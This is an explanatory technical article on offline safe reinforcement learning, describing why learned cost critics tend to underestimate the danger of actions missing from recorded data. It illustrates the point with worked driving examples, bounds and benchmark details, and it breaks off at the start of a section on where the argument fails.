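# Why learned cost critics underestimate danger outside their data, and how offline safe reinforcement learning responds

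## Learning under a cost limit from recorded data

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, while keeping some measure of harm below a set limit. Reinforcement learning usually uses trial and error to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as it can. Where errors injure people or wreck machines, researchers prefer to use existing records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of patients' treatment histories, with the physicians' decisions as the actions.

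Many of these systems rely on a cost critic, a learned function that predicts how much harm will follow from an action. The recorded data contains no outcomes for actions that nobody took, so it can't be used to check the critic's predictions for them.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process. For example, a vehicle on a winding road is in a state s at each time step (its position in the lane, its speed and the curve ahead). The policy π picks an action a (steering and throttle) with probability π(a|s), and the vehicle moves to a new state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. Each step yields a reward r(s,a), here the metres of progress made, and a cost c(s,a), here 1 if a wheel is outside the lane and 0 otherwise. Rewards and costs t steps ahead are multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor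 γ is between 0 and 1, so later ones count for less. With γ = 0.99, a wheel outside the lane 100 steps from now counts as a cost of about 0.37.

Write J_r(π) for the expected total discounted reward of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected total discounted cost. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ,

where κ is the cost limit, a number that a person chooses.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a cost limit over the simpler method of subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the vehicle leaves its lane. They object that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the vehicle cuts the bends, and if it is too large, the vehicle may learn nothing. They also point out that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point,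 below which reducing the cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A limit expresses that point directly. It does not settle whether the cost measures the right thing; a cost that counts only lane departures, for example, leaves out tailgating.

The limit applies to the average cost across drives. A policy that keeps to its lane in nine drives out of ten and incurs a cost of 100 in the tenth has an average cost of 10, so it meets a limit of 10 (ignoring the discount). *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a stricter version that bounds the probability of a drive going over the limit. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) distinguishes hard constraints, which forbid a violation at any step, from soft constraints, which need only hold in expectation, and uses the soft kind.

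### The reward critic and the cost critic

Improving a policy requires estimates of each action's long-term reward and cost. The reward critic Q_r(s,a) predicts the total discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The cost critic Q_c(s,a) does the same for cost. Both are usually neural networks.

The true cost of an action obeys a simple recursion, the Bellman equation: it equals the cost of this step plus the discounted cost of everything from the next state onwards. Training exploits this. For each recorded transition (s, a, c, s'), the algorithm draws a next action a' from the policy it is currently training, and then moves Q_c(s,a) towards the Bellman target

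c + γQ_c(s',a'), with a' drawn from π(·|s').

Suppose the record contains a step in which the vehicle sped up before a bend. It stayed in its lane, so c = 0, but it reached the bend fast. The policy in training would brake there, and the critic currently predicts a cost of 4 for doing so. With γ = 0.9, the target for speeding up is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If the critic's prediction for speeding up was 2, training raises it towards 3.6. Over many such updates, the cost of running wide in the bend raises the critic's predictions for the decisions that led to it.

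Bootstrapping means training a critic towards a target that contains the critic's own prediction. It lets the algorithm evaluate a policy that never drove the recorded route, because each update needs only one recorded transition and one prediction. Levine and colleagues explain that repeating the update leads to the correct values from any starting point if every state and action has its own table entry and the transition probabilities are known exactly. This guarantee does not extend to a neural network fitted to a finite record.

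In the target, the cost c and the next state s' come from the recorded data, but the next action a' comes from the new policy, and the data may have no example of a' being taken in s'. The target's second term is then a guess, and the resulting mistake is called extrapolation error.

### The Lagrangian method

The critics supply predictions, but something still has to trade progress against lane departures. The most common device is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on cost. This price, the Lagrange multiplier, can never go below zero. The constrained problem becomes

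max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − κ).

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the usual online training loop. The algorithm runs the current policy and measures its average cost. It then adjusts the multiplier by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_c − κ)),

where K is a step size. Next it changes the policy so as to increase J_r − λJ_c, updates the critics on the new data, and starts again.

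With a limit of 10, K = 0.05 and λ starting at 0, a first measured cost of 30 raises λ to 1.0. The policy then slows down a little in bends and its cost drops to 20, which raises λ to 1.5. A cost of 12 raises it to 1.6. When the cost falls to 6, λ comes down to 1.4.

The multiplier λ in this example peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit, so the penalty is heaviest when it is no longer needed. The cost keeps falling, λ slowly decreases, the vehicle speeds up again and the cost rises above the limit again. Control engineers call this integral control, because λ is a running sum of past excesses. Stooke and colleagues damp the swings by adding two terms, one proportional to the current excess and one that reacts when cost is rising. This gives the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) version of the method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026)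 treats the classic and PID rules as special cases of a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances.

A designer could also train a single critic on the combined signal r − λc. Stooke and colleagues keep separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly, and a combined critic would be out of date after every change.

Without access to the road, an algorithm has no measured cost to put into the multiplier rule, so it uses a predicted one. In the simplest offline version, which Xu and colleagues call a naive approach, the algorithm averages the critic's estimate Q_c(s,a) over the recorded states, with actions drawn from the new policy, and requires that average to stay under the limit. It also restricts how far the policy may depart from the recorded behaviour. The multiplier therefore depends on the critic's accuracy. If the policy's real cost would be 30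 but the critic's estimate is 8, then with the numbers above λ falls by 0.1 and the policy becomes riskier.

### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in where their data come from. An on-policy algorithm learns from what the current policy has just done. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from other policies' actions, so it typically stores and reuses transitions from earlier versions of its policy while the newest version keeps driving and adding more. An offline algorithm learns from a fixed set of transitions, called the logged data, and cannot collect more. The policy that produced the logged data is called the behaviour policy. It may be a mixture of many different drivers, and the algorithm may have no description of any of them.

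Levine and colleagues note that, in principle, any off-policy algorithm can be used offline by loading the log into its replay buffer and setting the number of new driving steps to zero. The algorithm will run, but it may not learn anything useful, because without new driving it has no way to correct its mistakes.

Suppose the cost critic underestimates the cost of taking a blind bend at full speed. In online training, the policy tries the manoeuvre to make more progress, and the vehicle leaves its lane. Those transitions are added to the training data with a cost of 1 each, so the predicted cost rises and the policy stops taking the bend at full speed after a few violations. In offline training, the same error makes the policy favour the same manoeuvre, but no vehicle performs it. No new data contradicts the prediction, so the error can last until training ends.

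To do better than the recorded drivers, a policy has to act differently from them, so it cannot stick entirely to what the log contains. This raises what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, which are questions about what would have happened if the driver had acted otherwise. Standard supervised learning assumes that future cases will resemble the training cases, but here they are meant to differ.

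Even a learner that copies a perfect driver can make many mistakes on a long drive. Levine and colleagues describe a theoretical result for a learner that is given the best action for every state in the log but makes an error in a fraction ε of such states. Over a drive of H steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can instead drive, and receive the correct action for the states it actually reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the bounds are 1,000 mistakes and 1 mistake, ignoring constant factors. The first bound is larger because one early error can carry the vehicle into states unlike any in the log, where the error rate of 0.001 no longer applies.

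The finished policy is also hard to check. A supervised model can be tested on held-out labelled examples, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finding the true value of an offline policy usually requires interacting with the environment, which the offline setting forbids. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's reward or cost from data that other policies produced, but these estimates are often biased or highly variable.

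### Visitation distributions and density ratios

How far a policy departs from its log is something one can put a number on. The visitation distribution d^π(s,a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Write d_D(s,a) for the corresponding share in the data. The density ratio is d^π(s,a) divided by d_D(s,a), and it gives how much more often the policy visits a pair than the data do. Here is a road reduced to two pairs:

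| State and action | Share in data, d_D | Share under policy, d^π | Density ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, hold speed | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Bend, accelerate | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | 1 |

The average cost in the data is 0.02 per step. Multiplying each cost by its density ratio before averaging gives the new policy's average, 0.02 × 5 × 1 = 0.10. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes expected reward as a weighted average of this form, and the same identity holds for cost. Dividing the average by 1 − γ gives the discounted total, which for γ = 0.99 is 2 for the recorded drivers and 10 for the new policy. If the limit were 5, the policy trained on the log would exceed it even though the log's own cost is under the limit.

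We can compute the sum because the log contains some examples of accelerating in bends. If it contained none, d_D would be zero for that pair and there would be no recorded cost to multiply. A pair that appears rarely or never in the log is called out-of-distribution.

### The DSRL benchmark

Researchers test most of the methods in this field on a common benchmark, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It contains over 75,000 recorded trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, with one dataset per task.

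Twenty-one of the tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. In sixteen, a simple robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles. In the other five, a simulated body such as a walker or a swimmer has to move without going too fast. Eight similar tasks, with shorter episodes and a wider range of robots, come from Bullet-Safety-Gym. The remaining nine come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assigns a cost to collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

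For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained several online safe-learning algorithms, including PID Lagrangian methods, while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They merged the resulting trajectories, plotted each one by total cost and total reward, and used a density filter to remove some from the crowded parts of the plot. The behaviour policy is therefore a mixture of cautious and reckless policies, whose proportions they partly chose by filtering. For MetaDrive, they used a standard driver model and varied its aggressiveness.

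Real logs are rarely so varied, and the benchmark includes filters that deliberately degrade the data. One deletes the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the data, which leaves a "tempting" dataset where high reward mostly comes with high cost. Another relabels a few high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward.

The offline rule applies only to training. To score a finished policy, the benchmark runs it in the simulator for 20 episodes and adds up the cost of each episode without discounting. The cost limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. Normalised cost is the policy's average episode cost divided by the limit, so a policy with a cost of 30 under a limit of 20 scores 1.5. A tiny constant is added to both numbers in case the limit is zero. A normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe. Normalised reward scales the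 policy's total reward between the lowest and highest empirical totals for the task.

The benchmark measures undiscounted cost, so a critic that predicts discounted cost is predicting a different quantity. If violations are spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, an undiscounted limit of 20 corresponds to a discounted limit of only about 2 at γ = 0.99. If they come late in the episode, they add almost nothing to the discounted total.

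The published scores are also averages over the three limits and three training runs, which can hide a violation. A MetaDrive policy with an episode cost of 15 under every limit would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, for an average of 0.875. It would count as safe overall despite exceeding the strictest limit by 50%. Some later work uses a single tighter limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), for example, sets it at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other suites. The same MetaDrive policy would score 3 under that limit, so normalised costs from different papers are comparable only where the limits match.

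## How a cost critic acquires values for actions nobody tried

A neural network returns a number for any input, so a cost critic predicts a cost for every action in every state, including actions that no recorded driver took. Training corrects these predictions only at the recorded state-action pairs. Elsewhere, the predictions depend on how the network happens to generalise from those pairs.

Two consecutive states on the winding road are s1, on the straight, and s2, at the entrance to a blind bend. The log has many examples of drivers holding speed in s1, which has zero cost and always leads to s2. Every recorded driver braked in s2, but the policy in training accelerates there because that makes more progress. The vehicle then leaves the road and the drive ends at a cost of 20, although the critic predicts a cost of 2.

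With γ = 0.99, the Bellman target for holding speed in s1 is 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, but the correct value is 19.8. The policy therefore appears to satisfy a cost limit of 10 when its true cost is nearly twice that limit.

The log may contain thousands of examples of holding speed in s1, all with the correct cost and next state, but they don't help because each one produces the same wrong target. The error then spreads to earlier steps. If the vehicle always arrives at s2, the critic's estimate for the recorded action ten steps before the bend is 1.8 instead of 18.1. At this discount factor, the error takes about 69 steps to halve.

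### What counts as extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, which studied reward critics. The term covers both the wrong value at a pair (s',a') that is rare or absent in the log and the errors that value causes at other pairs through training.

For a critic stored as a table, with one entry per pair, they define the error exactly. Written for cost, it is

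ε(s,a) = Q_c^π(s,a) − Q_{c,D}^π(s,a),

where the first term is the policy's true cost and the second is the cost computed from the log. Computing values from a log amounts to solving a substitute environment, whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the log. In this substitute, an untried action ends the drive at once and yields whatever number the designer first put in the table. A cost table that starts at zero therefore treats every untried action as free, however long training runs.

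Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the error disappears for a policy, whatever the reward function, exactly when the transition frequencies in the log match the true probabilities at every state-action pair the policy visits. One recorded example of each such pair is enough in a deterministic environment, but a random environment may require infinitely many.

Methods that generalise between states estimate the value of an untried state-action pair from other pairs, instead of leaving it at the table's starting value. Fujimoto and colleagues give a small example with two states, A and B, and two actions, "go" and "return". Going from A earns a reward of 1 and leads to B, and returning from B earns nothing and leads back to A. The log contains one example of each, which together make up the best possible behaviour. Their learner values an action by averaging over recorded examples of the same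 action in similar states. Because it has only one example of "go", it gives that action the same value in A and B. With γ = 0.99, that value is 50.25, against 49.75 for returning. Both values are correct for the recorded pairs, but the resulting policy also chooses "go" in B, where it earns nothing.

Sampling noise is one of several other errors that can make a critic's prediction wrong. Suppose braking in s2 causes a skid one time in twenty. A log with ten examples of braking has a 60% chance of containing no skids, so the critic may well learn that braking is harmless. A thousand examples would put the estimated skid rate close to 5%. Fujimoto and colleagues count this noise as one cause of extrapolation error and call it model bias. It's more useful to separate it from the error on untried actions, because more recordings of the same drivers would reduce the noise in the value of braking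 but provide no information about accelerating.

A network may also be too small to represent the true costs, so it makes errors even at pairs that the log covers thoroughly. A larger network would reduce these errors. Finally, the environment is random, so the cost of a single drive can be above or below the average. The critic predicts only the average, so this difference is not an error in the critic.

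### Experiments with reward critics

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard off-policy algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. They trained new agents with no access to the simulator, on three kinds of log:

- In the "final buffer" test, the log held all one million steps from another DDPG agent's training. They added heavy random noise to that agent's actions so that the log would cover many states and actions.
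- In the "concurrent" test, two agents learned side by side from the same growing log, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- In the "imitation" test, the log held a million steps from a fully trained expert.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data in all three tests. The concurrent result is the most striking because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the gap appeared in every trial. The data-collecting agent's value estimates stayed stable while the offline agent's diverged. In the imitation test, the offline agent soon learned to take actions that the expert never took, because its critic had assigned them high values and the data had no examples to correct those values.

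Two further results suggest that untried actions cause the trouble. DDPG learned two very simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from just 5,000 steps of random actions, which were enough to cover these small environments. Fujimoto and colleagues' own method, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), generates actions resembling the logged ones and lets the policy adjust them within a set range. When they widened this range on expert data, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

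The failure also occurs when an agent has only a handful of actions to choose from, rather than a robot's continuous controls. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports it on Atari video games. When trained on data from a single behaviour policy, the existing algorithms it tested scored below that policy.

### How bootstrapping spreads the error

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, worked out how a wrong value travels. They compare the critic after k rounds of training with the optimal values. The total error at a pair is at most the new error made in fitting this round's target plus γ times the previous round's error at the next state. For a cost critic that evaluates a fixed policy π, the same argument gives

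u_k(s,a) ≤ b_k(s,a) + γ E[u_{k−1}(s',a')], with a' drawn from π(·|s'),

where u is the size of the total error and b is the size of the new fitting error. On the winding road, the critic fits its target in s1 perfectly, so b is zero there. The error in s2 is 18, and the error in s1 is 0.99 × 18 = 17.82. Training drives b down at recorded pairs, but it never directly reduces b at unrecorded ones.

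A small grid example illustrates how errors spread. The task is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the recorded policy heads for the bottom-right and only occasionally takes a random step. Ordinary training carried large errors from the rarely visited squares into the well-recorded ones. Much less error spread when training evaluated only the recorded policy's own behaviour, but that policy goes to the wrong corner.

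Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, on an expert's data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The resulting policies earned negative total reward, while the critic's estimates grew to huge positive numbers. Larger datasets did not fix this. In a typical run of this kind, performance improves at first and then falls sharply as training continues, which Levine and colleagues call "unlearning". This resembles overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, but overfitting normally shrinks as the dataset grows.

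The kind of data mattered more than the amount. An ordinary off-policy algorithm often did well on logs of random behaviour, where every action is equally likely and so none is out-of-distribution. It failed on logs of near-optimal behaviour, which contain no examples of mistakes. A cost critic trained on accident-free logs from careful drivers has the same problem.

Kumar and colleagues also derived a bound on the eventual loss in value when training may only consider policies from some permitted set Π. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

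γ/(1 − γ)² × C(Π) × δ + α(Π)/(1 − γ).

Here δ is the largest one-step fitting error under any permitted policy at each recorded state, averaged over those states. C(Π) measures how far the permitted policies stray from the data. It equals 1 when Π contains only the policy that produced the log, and it can be infinite when Π includes policies that visit unrecorded states. α(Π) measures how much good behaviour the restriction rules out. Enlarging Π lowers α and raises C. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier on the first term is 9,900, so even small fitting errors can matter, though this is a worst-case figure and real losses may be far smaller. The paper's own method, BEAR, is designed to permit any action with a reasonable probability in the log, without requiring the policy to choose it as often as the recorded policy did.

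Xu and colleagues apply the same argument to the cost critic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues train a safety critic on logged data and warn that errors from untried actions accumulate over repeated updates. They avoid evaluating such actions while training the critic, so that it does not overstate how safe an action is. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also warns that logged data can lead a critic to underestimate cost.

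### Whether bootstrapping is the root cause

If bootstrapping caused the error, a critic without it would be safe to use offline. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by extending the concurrent experiment to 57 Atari games. They paired an active agent, which played the game, with a passive agent that had the same network design and trained on the same batches in the same order.

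The passive agent generally failed. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive critic strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew with training.

Ostrovski and colleagues then trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets instead of its own. This eliminated the overestimation, but the passive agent still learned well only in the easiest games.

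In a harsher version, they copied a trained agent, stopped training the original, and let it keep playing to supply data. The copy therefore trained on data from the same policy it started with, yet its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Performance also collapsed when they dropped bootstrapping and fitted the network directly to the total rewards that followed each recorded action. The network fitted typical actions well but rare ones poorly, and a few errors are enough to make a policy that picks the highest-valued action choose badly.

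They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure, but that its cause is the network generalising wrongly to actions the data barely cover. This fits Kumar and colleagues' analysis, which explains how an existing error spreads but takes the initial error at untried actions as given. These experiments concern reward in video games, but the mechanism is not specific to reward. A cost critic fitted directly to recorded total costs would have no wrong targets, yet it could still predict 2 for accelerating in s2.

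The same experiments help to separate extrapolation error from its neighbours:

- Extra training made the passive agent worse, so the problem was not that it had trained too little.
- Both agents used the same network design, so a lack of capacity can't explain why only one of them failed. On simpler control tasks, wider networks narrowed the gap between the agents, while deeper ones widened it.
- Adding randomness to the game, by sometimes ignoring the agent's choice and repeating its previous action, made no substantial difference.
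- Adding randomness to the active agent's choices, which puts more of the neglected actions into the data, helped the passive agent substantially.
- Replacing 10–20% of the passive agent's data with its own experience greatly reduced the gap, and a half-and-half mixture closed it.

An offline learner cannot use the last of these cures. More logged data help somewhat, but the evidence is mixed. A larger store of past play slowed the passive agent's decline but did not prevent it. Levine and colleagues, however, cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts with an ordinary algorithm, although further practice improved it considerably. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) used logs up to 1,000 times larger than usual and found that many offline algorithms still levelled off well below the best possible performance. It attributes this mainly to long horizons,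 where many steps separate an action from its consequences.

### An exact formula for the error in a policy's cost

The bounds above limit how large the error can be. For the policy's overall cost, there is also an exact formula. Write Q̂_c for the learned critic, and P^πQ̂_c(s,a) for its average prediction one step later, when the next state comes from the real environment and the next action from the policy. The residual is the amount by which the critic fails to satisfy the Bellman equation at a pair:

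δ(s,a) = c(s,a) + γP^πQ̂_c(s,a) − Q̂_c(s,a).

This δ can be negative, unlike the error size in the bound above. *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this kind of average discrepancy the Bellman error and distinguishes it from the temporal-difference error, which is the discrepancy in a single transition and so varies by chance.

Let e = Q_c^π − Q̂_c be the true cost minus the predicted cost. The true cost satisfies Q_c^π = c + γP^πQ_c^π. Subtracting Q̂_c from both sides, and then adding and subtracting γP^πQ̂_c, gives

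e = [c + γP^πQ̂_c − Q̂_c] + γP^π(Q_c^π − Q̂_c) = δ + γP^πe.

So the error at a pair is the residual there plus the discounted error one step later. Substituting this equation into itself again and again turns the error into a sum of residuals along the policy's path:

e(s_0,a_0) = E[δ(s_0,a_0) + γδ(s_1,a_1) + γ²δ(s_2,a_2) + …].

Now average over the policy's starting states and first actions. The left side becomes J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π), the policy's true cost minus the critic's estimate of it. On the right, each pair counts according to how often the policy visits it, discounted by time. These weights are the visitation distribution d^π without its factor of 1 − γ, so dividing by that factor gives

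J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[c + γP^πQ̂_c − Q̂_c], with (s,a) drawn from d^π.

Training minimises the average squared residual, the gap between prediction and target, over the log, so each pair is weighted by its share of the data, d_D. But the error in the policy's cost depends on the residual weighted by d^π.

For a drive that starts in s1, the residual for holding speed is 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 1.98 = 0. The residual for accelerating in s2 is 20 − 2 = 18, since the drive ends there. The policy spends a discounted share of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 of its time accelerating in s2. Multiplying the residual by this share and dividing by 0.01 gives 17.82, the gap between the true cost of 19.8 and the estimate of 1.98. Accelerating in s2 never appears in the data, so the training loss can be zero while the cost estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

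Pairs that are rare in the data can also cause trouble. In the earlier two-row table, accelerating in a bend made up 2% of the data and 10% of the new policy's time. If the residual is 0.1 there and zero on the straight, the critic underestimates the recorded drivers' discounted cost by 0.2 and the new policy's by 1.0. (Each figure applies the formula to a critic with those residuals for the policy in question.) Fujimoto and colleagues call this training mismatch. They note that a designer can give such pairs more weight in training, but that no weighting helps with a pair missing from the log.

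The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 here, so an average residual of only 0.1 per step adds up to 10, the entire cost limit. Residuals can also cancel, so a critic that overestimates in some places and underestimates in others may estimate the total correctly and still be wrong about individual actions.

### Unseen actions and unseen states

Accelerating in s2 is an unseen action in a recorded state. A policy can also reach a state that no recorded driver did. Levine and colleagues point out that these two situations cause harm at different times.

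Unseen actions cause errors during training because the critic's values for them enter its targets and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts it, contaminate its other estimates. Unseen states don't affect standard training in this way, because no recorded transition leads to them and the algorithm never evaluates the critic at them. A small exception occurs when a recording stops before the drive has ended. Its last state appears as an s' with no recorded action after it, but the critic still has to supply a value for it.

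A single unseen action can lead to an unseen state. In a variant of the example, accelerating in s2 has no immediate cost and takes the vehicle to s3, halfway round the bend at a speed no recorded driver reached. The vehicle leaves the road from there, and the true cost of accelerating in s2 is still 20. The critic's prediction for s3 has no effect on its estimate for s1, because it appears in the formula with a plus sign in the residual at s2 and a minus sign in the residual at s3, and the two cancel. But once the vehicle is in s3, the policy has to choose an action in a state where neither it nor the critic has been trained, and a poor choice leads to another unfamiliar state.

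Small deviations are enough to start this over a long drive. A policy that takes an unrecorded action in 1% of steps has a 63% chance of taking at least one within 100 steps. Levine and colleagues show that if the policy's choice of actions differs from the recorded one by a KL divergence of at most ε in every state, then the distributions of visited states differ by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this multiplies ε by 10,000. They call the bound very loose in practice, but it suggests that staying close to the recorded actions also limits the drift into new states, though it keeps the policy's performance close to the recorded drivers' as well.

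*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) examined what happens when an agent trained offline starts to act. It found that the agent met state-action pairs clearly different from those in the log, and value estimates for such pairs can be very inaccurate. The problem tends to be worse when a single policy produced the log, because the agent easily leaves the narrow range of experience it covers.

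Avoiding untried actions does not always keep an agent within its data. A gust of wind or a patch of ice can push a vehicle into an unfamiliar state even if its policy copies the recorded drivers exactly. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan) argues that methods which only suppress untried actions offer little help once the agent is in such a state. Its method rewards actions that lead back towards well-recorded states.

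An agent can enter an infeasible state, one from which no policy can avoid a later violation, before it has broken any rule. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car moving too fast and too close to an obstacle for braking to prevent a crash. Even a perfectly accurate cost estimate would not help the car at that point, so the estimate has to be accurate earlier, while braking can still work.

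## Why the error tends to make danger look smaller

A critic's estimate of the cost of an untried action can be too high as easily as too low. Across all actions, these errors might roughly balance. But the policy uses the estimates to choose its actions, and it tends to choose the ones whose cost the critic has underestimated.

A cost critic's estimates contain errors, and a policy trained to lower its estimated cost drifts towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. A policy trained to maximize reward under a cost limit does the same, because a dangerous action appears to meet the limit only when the critic underestimates its cost. Bootstrapping then spreads the low estimates to other state-action pairs.

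### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, base their account on a result they credit to Thrun and Schwartz (1993). Suppose the critic's estimate Q̂_c for each action equals the true cost plus an error that averages zero. Then the lowest estimate is, on average, no higher than the lowest true cost:

E[min over a of Q̂_c(s,a)] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s,a).

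The lowest estimate can't exceed the estimate for the action with the lowest true cost, whatever the errors are. The estimate for that action is correct on average, so the lowest estimate is, on average, equal to or below the lowest true cost. This proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or equally large.

The size of the bias depends on details such as the number of actions compared. Suppose two actions have the same true cost, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lower estimate equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them. The expected gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the lower estimate is too low by about 0.56 on average. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is too low by about 1.54 on average, and with a hundred, by about 2.51.

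If ten actions all have a true cost of 12 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate will be about 8.9 on average. A policy that picks the action with that estimate appears to meet a limit of 10 when it actually exceeds it. Picking that action adds no danger here, because all ten are equally dangerous.

The bias shrinks when one action clearly has the lowest cost. With two actions and an estimation error with a standard deviation of 2, the bias is 1.13 if the true costs are equal but only 0.10 if they differ by 4. The effect is therefore strongest where differences between the critic's estimates are mostly noise.

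A vehicle's steering and throttle vary continuously, so its policy doesn't compare a list of actions. It adjusts its action in small steps in the direction that lowers the estimate. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapt an argument for this case from TD3, a reward-learning algorithm. Compare two policies, each one small step away from the current one. The policy π̂ follows the slope of the estimated cost, and the policy π follows the slope of the true cost. Averaged over states,

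Q̂_c(π̂) ≤ Q̂_c(π) ≤ Q_c(π) ≤ Q_c(π̂).

The first inequality holds because π̂ took the step that lowers the estimate most, and the last holds because π took the step that lowers the true cost most. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π on average. If it holds, the estimate for the policy that training produces is at or below that policy's true cost. If the critic starts out with a large enough upward bias, this conclusion no longer follows.

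### How a cost limit selects for low errors

Once a policy meets its cost limit, training stops reducing cost and increases reward instead. This also favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

Suppose that taking a bend at high speed has a true cost of 12 and the critic's error has a standard deviation of 2. For simplicity, suppose also that a limit of 10 applies to each action separately. The action passes if the error is below −2, which has a probability of 16%. If there are ten such actions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. When fast driving earns more reward than anything safe, the policy chooses an action that passes. The estimated cost of such an action averages about 9, so the policy appears to stay below the limit by a margin of about 1.

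Overestimating cost has milder consequences. An action with a true cost of 8 has a 16% chance of looking too dangerous to use, in which case the policy loses some reward but violates no constraint. So even if the critic's errors are symmetrical, the policy tends to err towards unsafe actions.

The result depends heavily on how uncertain the critic is about the action:

| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that one action of true cost 12 passes a limit of 10 | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
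|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 2% | 21% |
| 2 | 16% | 82% |
| 4 | 31% | 98% |

Errors tend to be largest for unfamiliar actions. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a simple regression whose fitted line approaches the true relationship as observations increase. If the log contains many examples of a dangerous action, the critic will almost never rate it as safe. The dangerous actions that the critic wrongly places under the limit are mostly those with few examples or none.

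Critics that predict something other than total cost also tend to underestimate danger. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses a hazard critic, which predicts the worst single violation ahead. According to the paper, taking the minimum over every possible action includes actions missing from the log, which leads the critic to underestimate the hazard.

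### How later estimates inherit the bias

The cost estimate for the chosen action becomes part of the Bellman target for the previous step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the opposite error for reward, where taking a maximum selects overestimates and bootstrapping propagates them.

Errors selected in this way tend to have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. As calculated earlier, an average underestimate of 0.1 per step is enough to hide a total cost equal to the limit of 10.

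Cost errors are more limited than reward errors in one respect. True costs are never negative, so if a designer clips the critic's output at zero, it can't underestimate a cost of 12 by more than 12. Reward estimates have no such nearby limit, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiments they grew to huge positive numbers. But this limit also makes the cost error harder to notice, because a cost estimate of 1 or 2 looks like a sign of safety, while an absurdly large reward estimate is an obvious sign of failure.

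### Where the argument can fail

The calculations above assume errors that average zero for every action. Real critics may violate this in either direction.

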